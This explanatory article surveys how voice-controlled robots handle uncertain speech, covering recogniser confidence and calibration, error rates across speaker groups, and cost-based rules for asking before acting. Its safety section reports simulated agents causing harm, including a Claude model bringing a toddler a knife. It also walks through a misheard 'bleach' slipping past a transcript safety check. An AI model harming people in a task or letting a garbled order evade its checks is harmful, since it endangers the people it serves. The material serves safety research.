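# How robots handle uncertain speech and avoid acting on misheard commands

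## How does a robot turn speech into action, and where does doubt enter?

A voice-controlled robot moves in response to spoken orders. Some are consumer products, such as Amazon's Astro, a small wheeled home robot that checks on the house or plays music when its owner asks. Others are research machines, such as wheelchairs that drive themselves to a place the user names. Nearly all rely on a speech recogniser, software that turns recorded speech into text, and recognisers make mistakes. A mistake that would usually just put a wrong word on a phone screen can make a robot move in a way nobody ordered. Since the 2000s researchers have therefore built robots that estimate how likely they are to be right about what a person said or meant, and use the estimate to decide whether to act, ask, wait or refuse.

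### One command, from microphone to wheels

Doshi and Roy (2008), in *Spoken Language Interaction with Model Uncertainty*, built the speech system for one such wheelchair and described the usual design as three parts that work in sequence. The recogniser identifies the words, a dialogue manager infers what the user wants and picks what to say or do next, and a controller moves the robot. In their example of a failure, the user asks for the copy machine and the recogniser returns "coffee machine".

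The error passes easily through the rest of the chain because "Go to the coffee machine" is a fluent sentence that names a real place. The dialogue manager matches it to a known destination, and the controller plans a path and steers around the furniture. Every part after the recogniser works as designed, but the user ends up in the wrong room. If the recogniser passed on only that sentence, the later parts had no way to detect that "copy" had also been a candidate.

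Many newer robots replace the dialogue manager with a planner built on a language model, which breaks a request into steps the robot can perform. Some merge listening, interpreting and planning in a single network. Either way, hypotheses about the words, the addressee or the goal can change until one of them becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request ready for execution. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, call this point the commitment boundary. In the wheelchair, the boundary is easy to inspect because it lies where the dialogue manager sends a destination to the controller. Xu and colleagues note that it is harder to find in an integrated network.

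### What the recogniser passes on

A modern recogniser builds its text from word fragments. At each step it scores every fragment in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It does not simply take the likeliest fragment each time. Many recognisers use beam search, which Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, describe: the software keeps several unfinished sentences alive, extends each of them, and ranks them by their total score. The winner becomes the transcript. The top few sentences, in order, form the n-best list. For the wheelchair command it might look like this, with invented costs (lower is better):

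1. go to the coffee machine (41.2)
2. go to the copy machine (41.5)
3. go to a copy machine (43.0)

The recogniser used in *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (2024) calculates each cost by adding an acoustic part and a language part. Roughly, the acoustic part measures how badly the words fit the sound, and the language part measures how unusual the phrase is. If "coffee machine" is the more common phrase, that alone can make the recogniser choose it when the candidates are otherwise close.

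Recognisers can also attach a confidence score, an estimate of how likely an output is to be right. Jia and Van hamme's baseline scores a word by averaging the probabilities of its fragments. Suppose "go", "to", "the" and "machine" each score 0.99 and "coffee" scores 0.55. The sentence average is 0.90, which is high enough to hide the low score for "coffee", the only word that determines where the wheelchair goes.

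The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy has a similar blind spot. Word error rate compares the transcript with what the person really said and counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), divided by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a user says "go to the copy machine" and the robot hears "go to the coffee machine", one of the five words is wrong, an error rate of 20%. Hearing "go to a copy machine" gives the same error rate, but the robot would still take the user to the right place.

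Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, raise a different objection, that a recogniser that must always output a word will output a plausible one when the sound is too poor to tell. They trained a version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser to output a placeholder instead, so that the wheelchair would receive "go to the [unclear] machine". To decide how heavily to penalise placeholders, they asked 42 people which of two transcripts seemed more reliable. The penalty that best fit the answers was about half as large for a word lost behind a placeholder as for a wrong word. Those people were judging transcripts of medical speech and meetings. A wheelchair user might well want a higher penalty for wrong words, since a wrong word can send the wheelchair to the wrong place, while a placeholder prompts a question.

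Passing on only the top transcript discards information that the recogniser has already computed. *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning* (2024) reports a word error rate of 8.40% for the top transcript on a standard set of spoken flight requests. Always picking the best transcript in the n-best list, which requires knowing what was actually said, would lower the rate to 5.31%, a reduction of more than a third. Given a compact map of the competing words, GPT-3.5, now an old language model, closed a third of the gap in identifying requests between the top transcript and that ideal choice, but the smallest model tested did worse with the alternatives than without them.

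Doshi and Roy's dialogue manager simply counts how often certain keywords occur in the n-best list. In the list above, "copy" appears twice and "coffee" once, which is at least a reason to ask. But the list doesn't include tone of voice. Marge, Espy-Wilson and Ward (2020) give the example of "oops" in *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots*, the report of a 2019 US National Science Foundation workshop. The word can signal a minor slip or a surprise that forces the robot to replan everything, and sometimes the robot can tell which only from the voice.

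### When a confidence score can be trusted

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the model is correct. A model that assigns 80% confidence "should be correct about 80% of the time" (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025, *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*).

Suppose that over a month the wheelchair's recogniser scores 100 commands at 0.9 and 50 commands at 0.6. If 90 of the first group and 30 of the second are right, the scores are calibrated. If instead only 70 of the first group are right, a wheelchair that drives off without asking whenever the score reaches 0.9 will make 30 wrong trips where its designer expected 10. Expected calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by group size, which here gives (100 × 0.20 + 50 × 0) / 150, or about 0.13. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap for any group, here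 0.20.

A recogniser's score for a word can differ widely from the chance that the word is correct. For clean audiobook recordings, Jia and Van hamme measured an average error of 1.67% in a recogniser's raw word scores, but 17.91% in the worst group. Beam search causes part of this error. The winning sentence may contain a fragment that ranked second at its step, and a second-ranked fragment can never have a probability above one half, even when it is correct. A small add-on that learns from the ranks and scores cut the average error to 0.35% and the worst group's error to 8.17%. The worst group matters more than the average for a robot, because a rare, badly scored command can still start a movement.

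Heavy noise tends to make confidence scores too high. Huo and colleagues ran Whisper on recordings with added speech-like noise. The scores stayed fairly well calibrated until the noise was about 5 to 10 decibels louder than the voice. In the worst conditions, 10 to 20% of all fragments were both wrong and scored above 0.7.

A robot also needs confidence scores that are higher for correctly heard commands than for misheard ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A recogniser that is right on 70% of commands and scores every one of them 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help the robot choose which commands to question. Whisper's raw scores separated right from wrong poorly, even in mild noise. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, about a quarter of the wrong fragments passed and about a quarter of the right ones failed.

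### Four things to be unsure of

Everything so far concerns recognition uncertainty, which is doubt about which words the person spoke. *Pragmatic Embodied Spoken Instruction Following in Human-Robot Collaboration with Theory of Mind* (2024) gives the example of a household robot that mishears "tomato" as "potato" because of noise or the speaker's pronunciation. According to the paper, research on robots that follow spoken instructions often assumes that such errors never happen.

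Perfect hearing leaves intent uncertainty, doubt about what the speaker wants done. In *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026) a person tells a robot to "take that mug" while two mugs stand side by side. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, complain that roboticists use the three words of their title interchangeably, and propose to keep them apart:

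| Term | Meaning | Example command |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | two or more distinct readings | "Pick up the apple on the table", with several apples there |
| Vagueness | no sharp boundary | "Clean this table thoroughly" |
| Uncertainty | missing knowledge | "Pick up the toy car from under the table", when the robot cannot see under it |

The distinction matters in practice because these cases need different remedies. The robot can ask one question to find out which apple the user means. For the toy car, it can move and look instead of asking. "Thoroughly" may require an agreed standard of cleanliness. The scheme fits speech less neatly. Sun and colleagues attribute ambiguity to the user's instruction, but they also count passing noise that disrupts speech recognition as ambiguity, even though the instruction itself may have been clear.

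Addressedness is whether an utterance was meant for the robot. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, imagine a voice agent that hears a television say "Order more milk" and places the order. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of people talking in front of a robot, describes a recorded case. A man utters one barely audible syllable, and the robot interrupts his next sentence with "comment?", French for "what?". People adapt by speaking louder, a little slower and more clearly when they address the robot, and their companions keep quiet.

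Finally, the robot's model of the speaker may be wrong, which is called model uncertainty. Doshi and Roy mention users who say "kettle" or "microwave" when they mean the kitchen. The recogniser may get "kettle" right while the dialogue manager isn't set up to treat it as this user's name for a room. The dialogue manager may also use wrong estimates of how often the recogniser errs, or of how much this user minds a wrong trip compared with one more question. Any of these errors makes its calculations wrong, however precise they are.

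A high confidence score for the recognized words doesn't remove the other doubts about a command. Latif and colleagues cap the probability that an action is right at the lowest of three probabilities: that the speech was meant for the agent, that the speaker was entitled to give the order, and that the agent received the content correctly.

### What the robot can do about it

With "coffee machine" at the top of the list and "copy machine" close behind, the wheelchair can act on the top reading, ask for confirmation ("Do you want to go to the coffee machine?"), or ask an open question ("Where would you like to go?"). Answers to the yes-or-no question are easier to recognise. In one of their simulations, Doshi and Roy assumed that the wheelchair would recognise the right keyword 70% of the time after a confirmation and 50% of the time after an open question. But a confirmation tests only one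 candidate, and after a "no" all the others are still possible.

Waiting makes sense while the person is still talking, because they may correct themselves. In Latif and colleagues' example, "Fifty, sorry, fifteen", a system that acts at "fifty" uses the wrong number. But waiting also delays the robot's response. *EarlyCommit* (Khan, 2026) describes a 21-word request for a red cup that a human helper would understand at the sixth word, with more than four seconds of speech still to come. A typical robot waits for the end before it transcribes and decides, whereas Khan's system chooses after every word whether to commit, wait or ask.

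A robot should stay silent when speech is meant for someone else, because even a polite question would intrude. Refusal is for orders that the robot understands but should not carry out, such as driving a wheelchair down a staircase.

Marge and colleagues distinguish non-understandings from misunderstandings. In a non-understanding, the robot has no clear interpretation of what was said, so it has an obvious reason to ask. In a misunderstanding, its interpretation is clear but wrong, and nothing prompts it to ask unless it has kept some measure of uncertainty from the recogniser. Too much doubt also does harm. *Vision and Language* (2026), on self-driving cars that take spoken or written instructions, warns that a planner biased too strongly towards "stop" or "wait" will freeze where other drivers expect it to continue. Any rule for choosing a response has to weigh the consequences of a wrong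 action against those of asking or holding back.

### Why a robot is not a phone line

Latif and colleagues describe earlier spoken dialogue systems as taking turns with a single user and filling in values, such as a destination, that the user could correct in the next turn. A caller who asked about flights to Boston and heard about Austin lost a few seconds correcting the mistake, but a robot that pours the wrong liquid into a pan cannot undo it.

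A robot also gets worse audio than a phone system does, partly because the speaker may be across the room instead of holding the microphone close to the mouth. Marge and colleagues point out that even in a quiet room with one person, the microphones pick up the robot's own motors and voice. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* that NAO, a small humanoid robot, has its microphones near its cooling fans. When bystanders talk, the robot must also separate the voices and work out who said what. Sending the audio to a large recogniser on a remote server can improve accuracy, but it adds a delay that varies with the network.

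Robots do have the advantage of knowing their own situation. If a robot has just started to move, Marge and colleagues suggest, "stop", "wait" and "no" become more likely and the recogniser should favour them. More broadly, they advised that every component should carry several hypotheses with a probability for each, because a recogniser that relies on a fixed table of states can handle little more than greeting customers. They also judged that no recogniser available in 2020 was ready for robots. Recognisers have improved a great deal since. Li and colleagues credit current ones with near-human accuracy in the right circumstances, but still list noise, overlapping talkers and the safe handling of misrecognised commands as deployment problems.

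### Misheard, or heard correctly and still unsafe

A spoken order can lead to harm if the robot mishears it or plans badly. For example, the recogniser may return "turn the heater on" when the user said "turn the heater off". *Vision and Language* adds that such an error can change a passenger's instruction to a car without the passenger knowing. A robot can also correctly recognise "put the metal bowl in the microwave" and carry out the order even though it is dangerous. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) examines this kind of planning failure.

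Measuring doubt about speech helps only with misheard commands. The robot may be right to give the order to microwave the metal bowl a confidence score of 0.99, because the user did say it. A check on the action itself, such as a rule against metal in microwaves, would stop the robot whether or not the user gave the order. But such a check would not stop the wheelchair from going to the coffee machine, because that trip is safe even though the user didn't ask for it.

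## How often do robots mishear, and can a mishearing cause harm?

Speech recognisers now make few mistakes when a healthy adult speaks clearly into a good microphone, but robots often lack these conditions. Förster and Holthaus (2025) relay other roboticists' complaint that some robots have their microphones behind covering material, a problem designers could avoid fairly easily by planning for speech from the start. Even with good microphones, robots may still mishear people who are old, ill or speaking a second language.

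### Speech that recognisers find hard

Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to Robots*, tested four leading recognisers on eight public collections of recordings. They chose the collections to cover specialist vocabulary, accents, noise, very young or old speakers, speech impairments and unscripted talk. Here are the word error rates for six of the eight, in percent:

| Speakers | Whisper-large v3 | CrisperWhisper | Canary-1B | Parakeet-1.1B |
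|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of many languages reading an English paragraph | 5.4 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| TED talks | 10.6 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Non-native speakers reading and telling stories | 17.9 | 11.1 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| People with cerebral palsy or ALS, reading | 26.0 | 31.9 | 30.6 | 25.9 |
| Dementia patients and a comparison group, talking freely | 33.0 | 57.8 | 32.9 | 37.1 |
| Children with a cleft lip and palate | 297.1 | 251.1 | 667.7 | 169.7 |

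An accent alone adds few errors when the speaker reads aloud, but error rates climb when several difficulties coincide. The dementia recordings combine illness and age with background noise and unscripted talk, and even the best recogniser gets about a third of the words wrong. A robot that helps older people at home could well hear speech like this. It might also make more errors than the table shows, because Pekarek Rosin and colleagues removed unintelligible files before the test, and none of the recordings came from a robot's own microphones.

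### Words that nobody spoke

The rates in the last row exceed 100% because word error rate also counts words that the recogniser adds. If a child says "ball" and the transcript reads "I'll see you tomorrow", one word is wrong and three are extra. That is four errors for one spoken word, a rate of 400%.

Pekarek Rosin and colleagues attribute most of the highest rates to such inventions, which researchers call hallucinations. They occurred especially when the child had said a single word, and in disordered speech. The paper gives no separate count of invented words, but the formula for word error rate sets a minimum. A recogniser can replace or drop each spoken word only once, so S + D cannot be larger than N, and therefore

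I / N ≥ WER − 1

For the children's recordings, Canary must have added at least 5.7 words for every word spoken, and Parakeet at least 0.7.

Sometimes a recogniser misidentified the language as Arabic or Korean and returned a random string of characters, which a robot can easily reject. A fluent English sentence is more dangerous because nothing in the text shows that the recogniser made it up.

Pekarek Rosin and colleagues recommend either Parakeet or Canary for robots. Canary seems a doubtful choice for a robot that takes one-word orders, since it did by far the worst on the collection with the most single words. But speech therapy sessions with these children are an extreme test, and short commands can be easier to recognise than long ones. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), three people each gave a robot arm 30 set commands. The recogniser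 got about 98% of them right, and its only mistakes were in longer instructions with several steps. With just three speakers, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 92%. The arm ignores any command that doesn't end with the word "execute", so a phrase the recogniser invented would rarely set it moving.

### Why a low error rate can mislead

Place names are much harder to recognize than set commands. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, asked people across the United States to say street names and ran the recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. On average, the models got 44% of the names wrong. The mistakes caused routing errors for every group of speakers, but the distance errors were twice as large for people whose primary language is not English.

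These models also do well on standard benchmarks, which can happen when street names are a small share of the words. Suppose a recording has 1,000 words, 20 of them street names. A recogniser that gets 44% of the names and 1% of the other words wrong makes about 19 mistakes, a word error rate of 1.9%. That rate looks excellent, but a taxi that relied on the recogniser would often go to the wrong street.

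Names are also hard to recognize because the rest of the sentence does little to narrow down the options. In a long sentence, the surrounding words make some candidates much more likely than others, but almost any street name could follow "take me to".

A wheelchair with only ten possible destinations can correct many garbled names by comparing the transcript with its list. But this will also change some garbled names to the wrong destination, and the error won't be apparent because that destination is also on the list.

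Training recognisers on more varied speech improves their accuracy. Zhou and colleagues used software to generate spoken names in diverse pronunciations, then trained recognisers further on fewer than 1,000 of these samples. Accuracy for people whose primary language is not English rose by nearly 60%. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 50% to 80% correct would count as 60%.

Even a low error rate adds up over a conversation. *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* (2025) examined dialogues from 2023 with an Alexa assistant for cooking and home improvement. The recogniser misheard 4.1% of the utterances, but 18.2% of the dialogues contained at least one error. Similarly, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100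 mistakes a day.

Many recognition errors cause no harm when the robot only talks. *Ain't Misbehavin'* (2024) describes conversations between non-native English speakers and Haru, a small tabletop robot. Recognition errors affected 95 of 396 turns, yet Haru's replies, which a language model wrote, mostly stayed on topic. A vague reply can suit a remark the robot only half understood, but a robot that fetches things has to choose a particular object.

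### Two routes from a wrong word to harm

Safety tests for voice-controlled machines often assume that speech has been transcribed correctly. For example, *From Intent to Action* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models authorise the right voice commands in a car, makes this assumption and leaves recognition errors to future work.

In *When Robots Mishear Us* (2026), Jia and Lemon simulated speech recognition errors and combined them with two existing safety benchmarks for robots, SafeAgentBench and POEX. The errors could lead the planning models to accept and execute harmful instructions. Some errors added harmful ambiguity but left the sentence structure intact, which gives the planner little reason to ask for clarification.

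A mishearing can cause harm in two ways. It can turn a harmless order into a plainly dangerous one, as when a user says "pour the bleach in the sink" and the recogniser returns "pour the bleach in the drink". The new sentence is fluent and the robot could carry it out, but a planner with good safety training should refuse because the danger is clear from the words. A mishearing can also produce a dangerous order that looks ordinary. If a user says "bring Sam the nut-free cookies" and the recogniser drops "free", the planner would need information about Sam's allergy to refuse.

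How often a robot carries out a dangerous misheard order depends on how often the recogniser errs, how often an error produces a dangerous order, and how often the planner accepts such an order. Suppose a household gives 100 orders a day and the recogniser gets five wrong. If one error in 100 is dangerous and the planner accepts half of the dangerous orders, the robot will carry one out about every 40 days. Five errors in 100 orders is realistic for many speakers, but the other two figures are invented. The share of errors that are dangerous is especially hard to estimate because it depends on what the household owns and what people there ask for. SafeAgentBench does not help much with this estimate because so many of its orders are hazardous even when heard correctly.

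Benchmarks of that kind are better suited to the second route, in which the spoken order is harmful and a recognition error helps it escape refusal. Suppose a child says "pour the bleach in the soup" and the recogniser returns "pour the beach in the soup". A safety check on the transcript finds no mention of bleach and allows the order. The planner then looks for an object that matches "beach" and finds a bottle labelled "bleach" on the counter, and the robot pours it into the soup.

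A transcription error can only defeat a refusal that would otherwise have happened, and systems refused few hazardous orders in early tests. Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) built *SafeAgentBench* out of concern that robots that plan with language models might carry out hazardous tasks flawlessly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the benchmark as 750 tasks in ten categories of hazard, with orders such as "Place the bread on the stove and turn it on". The most cautious of the eight systems tested rejected only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks. For a system like that, garbled transcripts can remove at most ten refusals in every hundred such orders. They may even prevent some harm if the planner can't make sense of the words.

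Newer systems refuse dangerous tasks more often, so mishearing could prevent more refusals, but these systems are still far from safe. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve agents built on models that take in both images and text. With a neutrally worded prompt, the agents safely refused in 27.3% of the hazardous household episodes and caused harm in 37.4%.

Harmful speech may also be harder to transcribe. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested two versions of Whisper on several kinds of unsafe speech and found noticeably higher error rates for talk of self-harm. The voices were synthetic, but the paper argues that the difficulty comes from the words and would probably persist with real speakers. The study did not test orders to robots, but if dangerous orders are also harder to transcribe, the recogniser would make more errors on the orders that most need checking.

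### Correcting the transcript automatically

A language model can try to correct the transcript before the planner uses it. In an example from *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision* (2025), a lecturer on animal behaviour mentions the ethologists Seitz and Lorenz, and the Canary recogniser writes "zeitz" and "lawrence". The language model restores both names. Going by sound alone is riskier. A simpler method that picks at random among similar-sounding names turned the anthropologist Margaret Mead into "margaret mit".

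A robot command may provide hardly any context for correcting a mishearing, unlike a lecture, which provides plenty. If a command is misheard as "Go to the coffee machine," a correction model given only that sentence will leave it unchanged because nothing in it looks wrong. The model may also introduce errors by replacing an unusual but correctly heard command with a more common one.

The robot can get some of the missing context from its surroundings. The system in *Pragmatic Embodied Spoken Instruction Following in Human-Robot Collaboration with Theory of Mind* interprets noisy speech using the task the person and robot share. It identified the speaker's goal more accurately than the recognisers and multimodal language models it was compared with, and the human-robot team finished the task fastest with it.

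The safety check should run after speech correction, because correcting a misheard word can recover a dangerous order. In the soup example, a model correctly changes "beach" back to "bleach", and a check run afterward can catch the bleach. If the check ran earlier, it would pass the order with "beach" in it, and the planner would then receive a clear instruction to pour bleach into the soup.

### What simulated errors leave open

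A simulated error shows how a planner responds to a particular wrong sentence. It can't show how often a speech recogniser would produce that sentence from real speech in a noisy kitchen, or whether someone nearby would notice the robot reaching for the wrong bottle in time to stop it.

The planner may also behave differently once it controls a body. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when given the situations as text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. Still, a planner that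 refuses to act on a dangerous transcript in a text-only test might act on it when controlling a robot.

Simulation can also make a model seem more reckless than it would be around real people. In *Look Before You Jump In*, agents often called a baby in the scene a doll and continued the task, unless the prompt included a sentence about how to treat the scene. It's hard to know what those agents would have done around a real baby, because no one can run that test.

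There appears to be no public report of a robot injuring someone because it misheard an order. The best-known mishap happened at a hotel in Japan, where a bedroom robot mistook a guest's snoring for speech and kept asking him to repeat his request. But few robots have been in a position to cause an injury this way. According to Rachman and colleagues, most robots in use are industrial machines that repeat a single task, and only about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024, although about 82,000 are projected for 2026. If a misheard order did cause an accident, investigators might blame the robot's planning or grip unless someone had kept the audio and transcript.

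## When should a robot ask before it acts?

The simplest rule is a fixed confidence threshold. For example, the wheelchair drives off if the recogniser's score is at least 0.9 and asks the user to confirm if it is lower. Some dialogue systems use several thresholds. Suppose a user asking for directions says "I can see a red building". The system continues if the score is high, and repeats the phrase in passing if it is somewhat lower ("Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?"). It asks "A red building?" if the score is lower still, and discards the phrase if the score is very low. Skantze gives this example in *Making grounding decisions* (2007) and remarks that designers mostly choose such thresholds by intuition.

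A single set of thresholds also treats every command alike. *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) uses data from a conference-room booking system to estimate how serious each kind of error was, and then sets a separate threshold for each state of the dialogue. Skantze reports that the best threshold in many states was zero, so the system did best by accepting whatever it heard. A wheelchair could perhaps do the same with "turn on the lamp", but hardly with "go down the ramp". If both commands share a threshold, the wheelchair will either ask about the lamp too often or not check often enough before going down the ramp.

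### Weighing a mistake against a question

Let p be the probability that the robot has understood the command correctly, G the gain from a right action, C the cost of a wrong one, and k the cost of a question. Assume for now that a question always settles the matter. The robot can then expect:

- from acting: pG − (1 − p)C
- from asking: G − k

Acting is at least as good as asking when

pG − (1 − p)C ≥ G − k

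which rearranges to

(1 − p)(G + C) ≤ k

and so to

p ≥ 1 − k / (G + C)

The middle line is the easiest to interpret. A wrong action does damage C and forfeits the gain G, so the total loss from a mistake is G + C. Multiplying this by the chance of a mistake gives the expected loss from not asking. If that is more than k, the penalty for asking, the robot should ask.

Suppose a robotic wheelchair is 95% sure of the destination. It earns 100 points for a correct trip and loses 10 for asking a question. If a wrong trip loses 50 points because the user ends up in the wrong room, going without asking earns an average of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5 points. If a wrong trip leads down a steep ramp and loses 500 points, the average is only 95 − 25 = 70. Asking first earns 100 − 10 = 90 points in both cases, so the wheelchair should ask only when a mistake could take the user down the ramp.

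| | Wrong room (C = 50) | Steep ramp (C = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for acting | 0.933 | 0.983 |
| Value of acting at p = 0.95 | 92.5 | 70 |
| Value of asking | 90 | 90 |
| Better choice | act | ask |

A compromise threshold of 0.95 for both trips would work badly for the ramp. At p = 0.96, the wheelchair would take the ramp when it should have asked, which loses 14 points. At p = 0.94, it would ask about the harmless trip when it should have gone, which loses only 1 point.

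The threshold stays below 1 as long as asking a question carries any penalty. Even with C = 5,000 it is 0.998, so about one in 500 commands the robot accepts at that score is still wrong. If the penalty for a question is as large as the penalty for a mistake, the threshold falls to zero. This is one possible explanation for the result from the room-booking system.

### Where the rule comes from

The idea goes back at least to Chow (1970), who worked out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, state the general rule that a program should decline when the expected loss from its best available answer exceeds a fixed loss for declining. Chow counted every error as a loss of 1, so the program declines when 1 − p, the probability that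 its best answer is wrong, exceeds the loss for declining. The wheelchair's rule has the same form, with k / (G + C) as the loss for declining, which is 1/15 for the wrong room and 1/60 for the ramp.

*Learning with Rejection* gives the example of a telephone system, which can decline by passing the caller to a customer representative. A robot in someone's kitchen usually has no representative to call, so it has to ask the person who gave the order.

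*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied expected utility to software that offers help. LookOut, a program for Microsoft Outlook, estimated from an email how likely the reader was to want an appointment scheduled. It could then do nothing, ask, or fill in the calendar. In one mode it asked aloud and listened for "yeah" or "go away". With three options there are two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting.

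The lower threshold matters when a robot isn't sure it received a command at all. Asking then earns the 100 points only if there was a request, so it is worth 100p − 10, while doing nothing is worth 0 if silence has no penalty. For the steep ramp, the wheelchair should stay silent below p = 0.10, ask between 0.10 and 0.98, and act above that. The upper threshold is slightly lower than before because asking no longer earns the full gain when the robot is wrong.

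Horvitz also let the utilities change with the situation. An unwanted action annoys someone concentrating on other work more than someone idle, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

In 2026, Latif and colleagues adapted Chow's rule to agents that act on what they hear and can ask a question instead of acting. Their Proposition 1 gives the formula derived above. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 0.3 for asking, an action with C = 1 needs p of at least 0.85, and one with C = 10 needs at least 0.97. The same recording can therefore be clear enough for reading out the weather but not for placing an order. The formula covers only requests addressed to the agent.

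### Robots that estimate the cost of a task

Divers can't talk to Aqua2, a swimming robot, so they program it by holding up printed markers. *Towards Quantitative Modeling of Task Confirmations in Human–Robot Dialog* (Sattar and Dudek, 2011) presents a way for such a robot to decide when to ask for confirmation. A companion paper, *Reducing Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes the method in more detail.

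The robot treats the commands it has read as noisy evidence of the commands the diver meant. It uses a hidden Markov model, which has three tables of probabilities: how likely each command is to come first, how likely one command is to follow another, and how often the system misreads one command as another. The robot uses these tables to calculate the likelihood of a whole program, such as "forward, 9, left, 6". The same calculation would work for spoken words.

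Before it moves, the robot also runs the program in a simulator and calculates a penalty from the total distance, the farthest and average distance from the diver, and the time taken. These matter because a robot that fails far away in murky water is hard to recover, and a long task keeps the diver under water. A decision function combines the penalty with the program's likelihood. Its value rises with the penalty and falls with the likelihood, and the robot asks the diver if the value is above a threshold. The robot sets the threshold by simulating the other programs the diver might have meant and averaging their penalties.

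Unlike the cost-based rule, this function leaves out the burden of asking a question, and its cost term covers carrying out the program, whether or not the diver meant it. A long trip can therefore prompt a question even when the robot has read every marker correctly. Oddly, the averaged threshold also makes the robot less likely to ask when every plausible reading is dangerous, because the average is then high.

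Sattar and Dudek tested the method on ten people, who each entered three programs three times, for 90 trials. They used a mouse to draw strokes from a vocabulary of 18 that were easy to get slightly wrong. No robot moved during the test. When people entered the programs correctly, only the longest one triggered a confirmation request. One participant drew "left 9" instead of "left 6" and told the robot to follow a target without first calibrating its tracker. The confirmation request made the participant notice and fix both mistakes.

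In a pool and a lake in Québec, divers then programmed the real robot with markers. The robot asked for confirmation before running risky or demanding programs and ran the others at once, but the researchers collected no measurements there. None of these tests used spoken commands or included a comparison group that worked without confirmations. The experiments show that the method catches some mistakes, but not how many accidents it would prevent.

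When a robot asks a user to confirm a whole program, the question doesn't identify which part prompted it. Sattar and Little (2014), in *Ensuring safety in human-robot dialog*, addressed this with what they call token-risk grounding. Their system again compares likely alternative programs by likelihood and cost, but it also asks about the individual commands responsible for a high cost, so the user can confirm or change just those. They tried it on two simulated tasks and on two indoor robots, a PR2 and a TurtleBot, and report that people spent less time reprogramming overall. The abstract describes the orders as sequences of commands but doesn't specify whether people spoke them.

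*SMARTTALK*, by Fabbri and Sattar, describes a robot that takes spoken commands. Google's recogniser transcribes each command, and a simple classifier estimates which intent it expresses, such as "deliver" or "clean". If no intent is likely enough, the robot states its best guess and asks for confirmation. The classifier correctly identified the intent of eleven out of twelve commands for a home robot.

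SMARTTALK applies a separate threshold to risk, which other software has to calculate. Because it checks confidence and risk separately, it can't weigh one against the other. With a minimum confidence of 0.9 and a maximum risk of 600, the wheelchair would take the ramp at p = 0.95, although asking is worth 20 points more. The classifier also works from the transcript alone, so it can give a high score to words that nobody said. When the score passes the confidence threshold, the system adds its own guess to the training data, so a high-scoring mistake becomes an example for later commands.

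### What questions cost people

In Sattar and Dudek's user study, programming took about 50% longer with confirmations than without. For two of the three programs, users who were asked to confirm had to enter the whole program again, so a spoken "yes" should add much less time. The 50% figure gives an idea of how much time a question adds when it makes people repeat themselves.

In Skantze's study, people rated their satisfaction from 0 to 6 after using the directions system. The total number of syllables in the dialogue predicted the ratings better than the other measures of length, and by the fitted curve, a dialogue twice as long scored about 1.5 points lower. This drop can't be attributed entirely to questions, because long dialogues also contain more misunderstandings, which may be what annoyed people.

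A question is also more disruptive at a bad moment. Horvitz timed several people reading email and found that they wanted more time to read longer messages before accepting help with them. LookOut therefore delayed its offers of help, and it withdrew with an apologetic gesture if nobody answered. A robot could likewise wait until its user is off the phone to ask which cup to fetch, provided nothing urgent depends on the answer.

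If designers set k too low, the robot may do little except ask. In one of their simulations, Latif and colleagues used an optimiser to look for the policy with the highest expected utility. The policy it found asked in 78% of cases and never acted. The researchers conclude that designers should treat the burden on users as a separate objective.

People may also say yes out of habit. If the wheelchair asks "Do you want the coffee machine?" several times a day and is nearly always right, its user has little reason to listen closely to the destination. Skantze's cost model leaves this out because it assumes that users won't confirm a wrong guess. The only cost it assigns to asking about a wrong guess is the number of syllables in the exchange.

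The formula can include habit. Let h be the share of wrong guesses to which the user says yes anyway. A question then prevents only a fraction 1 − h of the mistakes, and the threshold becomes

p ≥ 1 − k / ((1 − h)(G + C))

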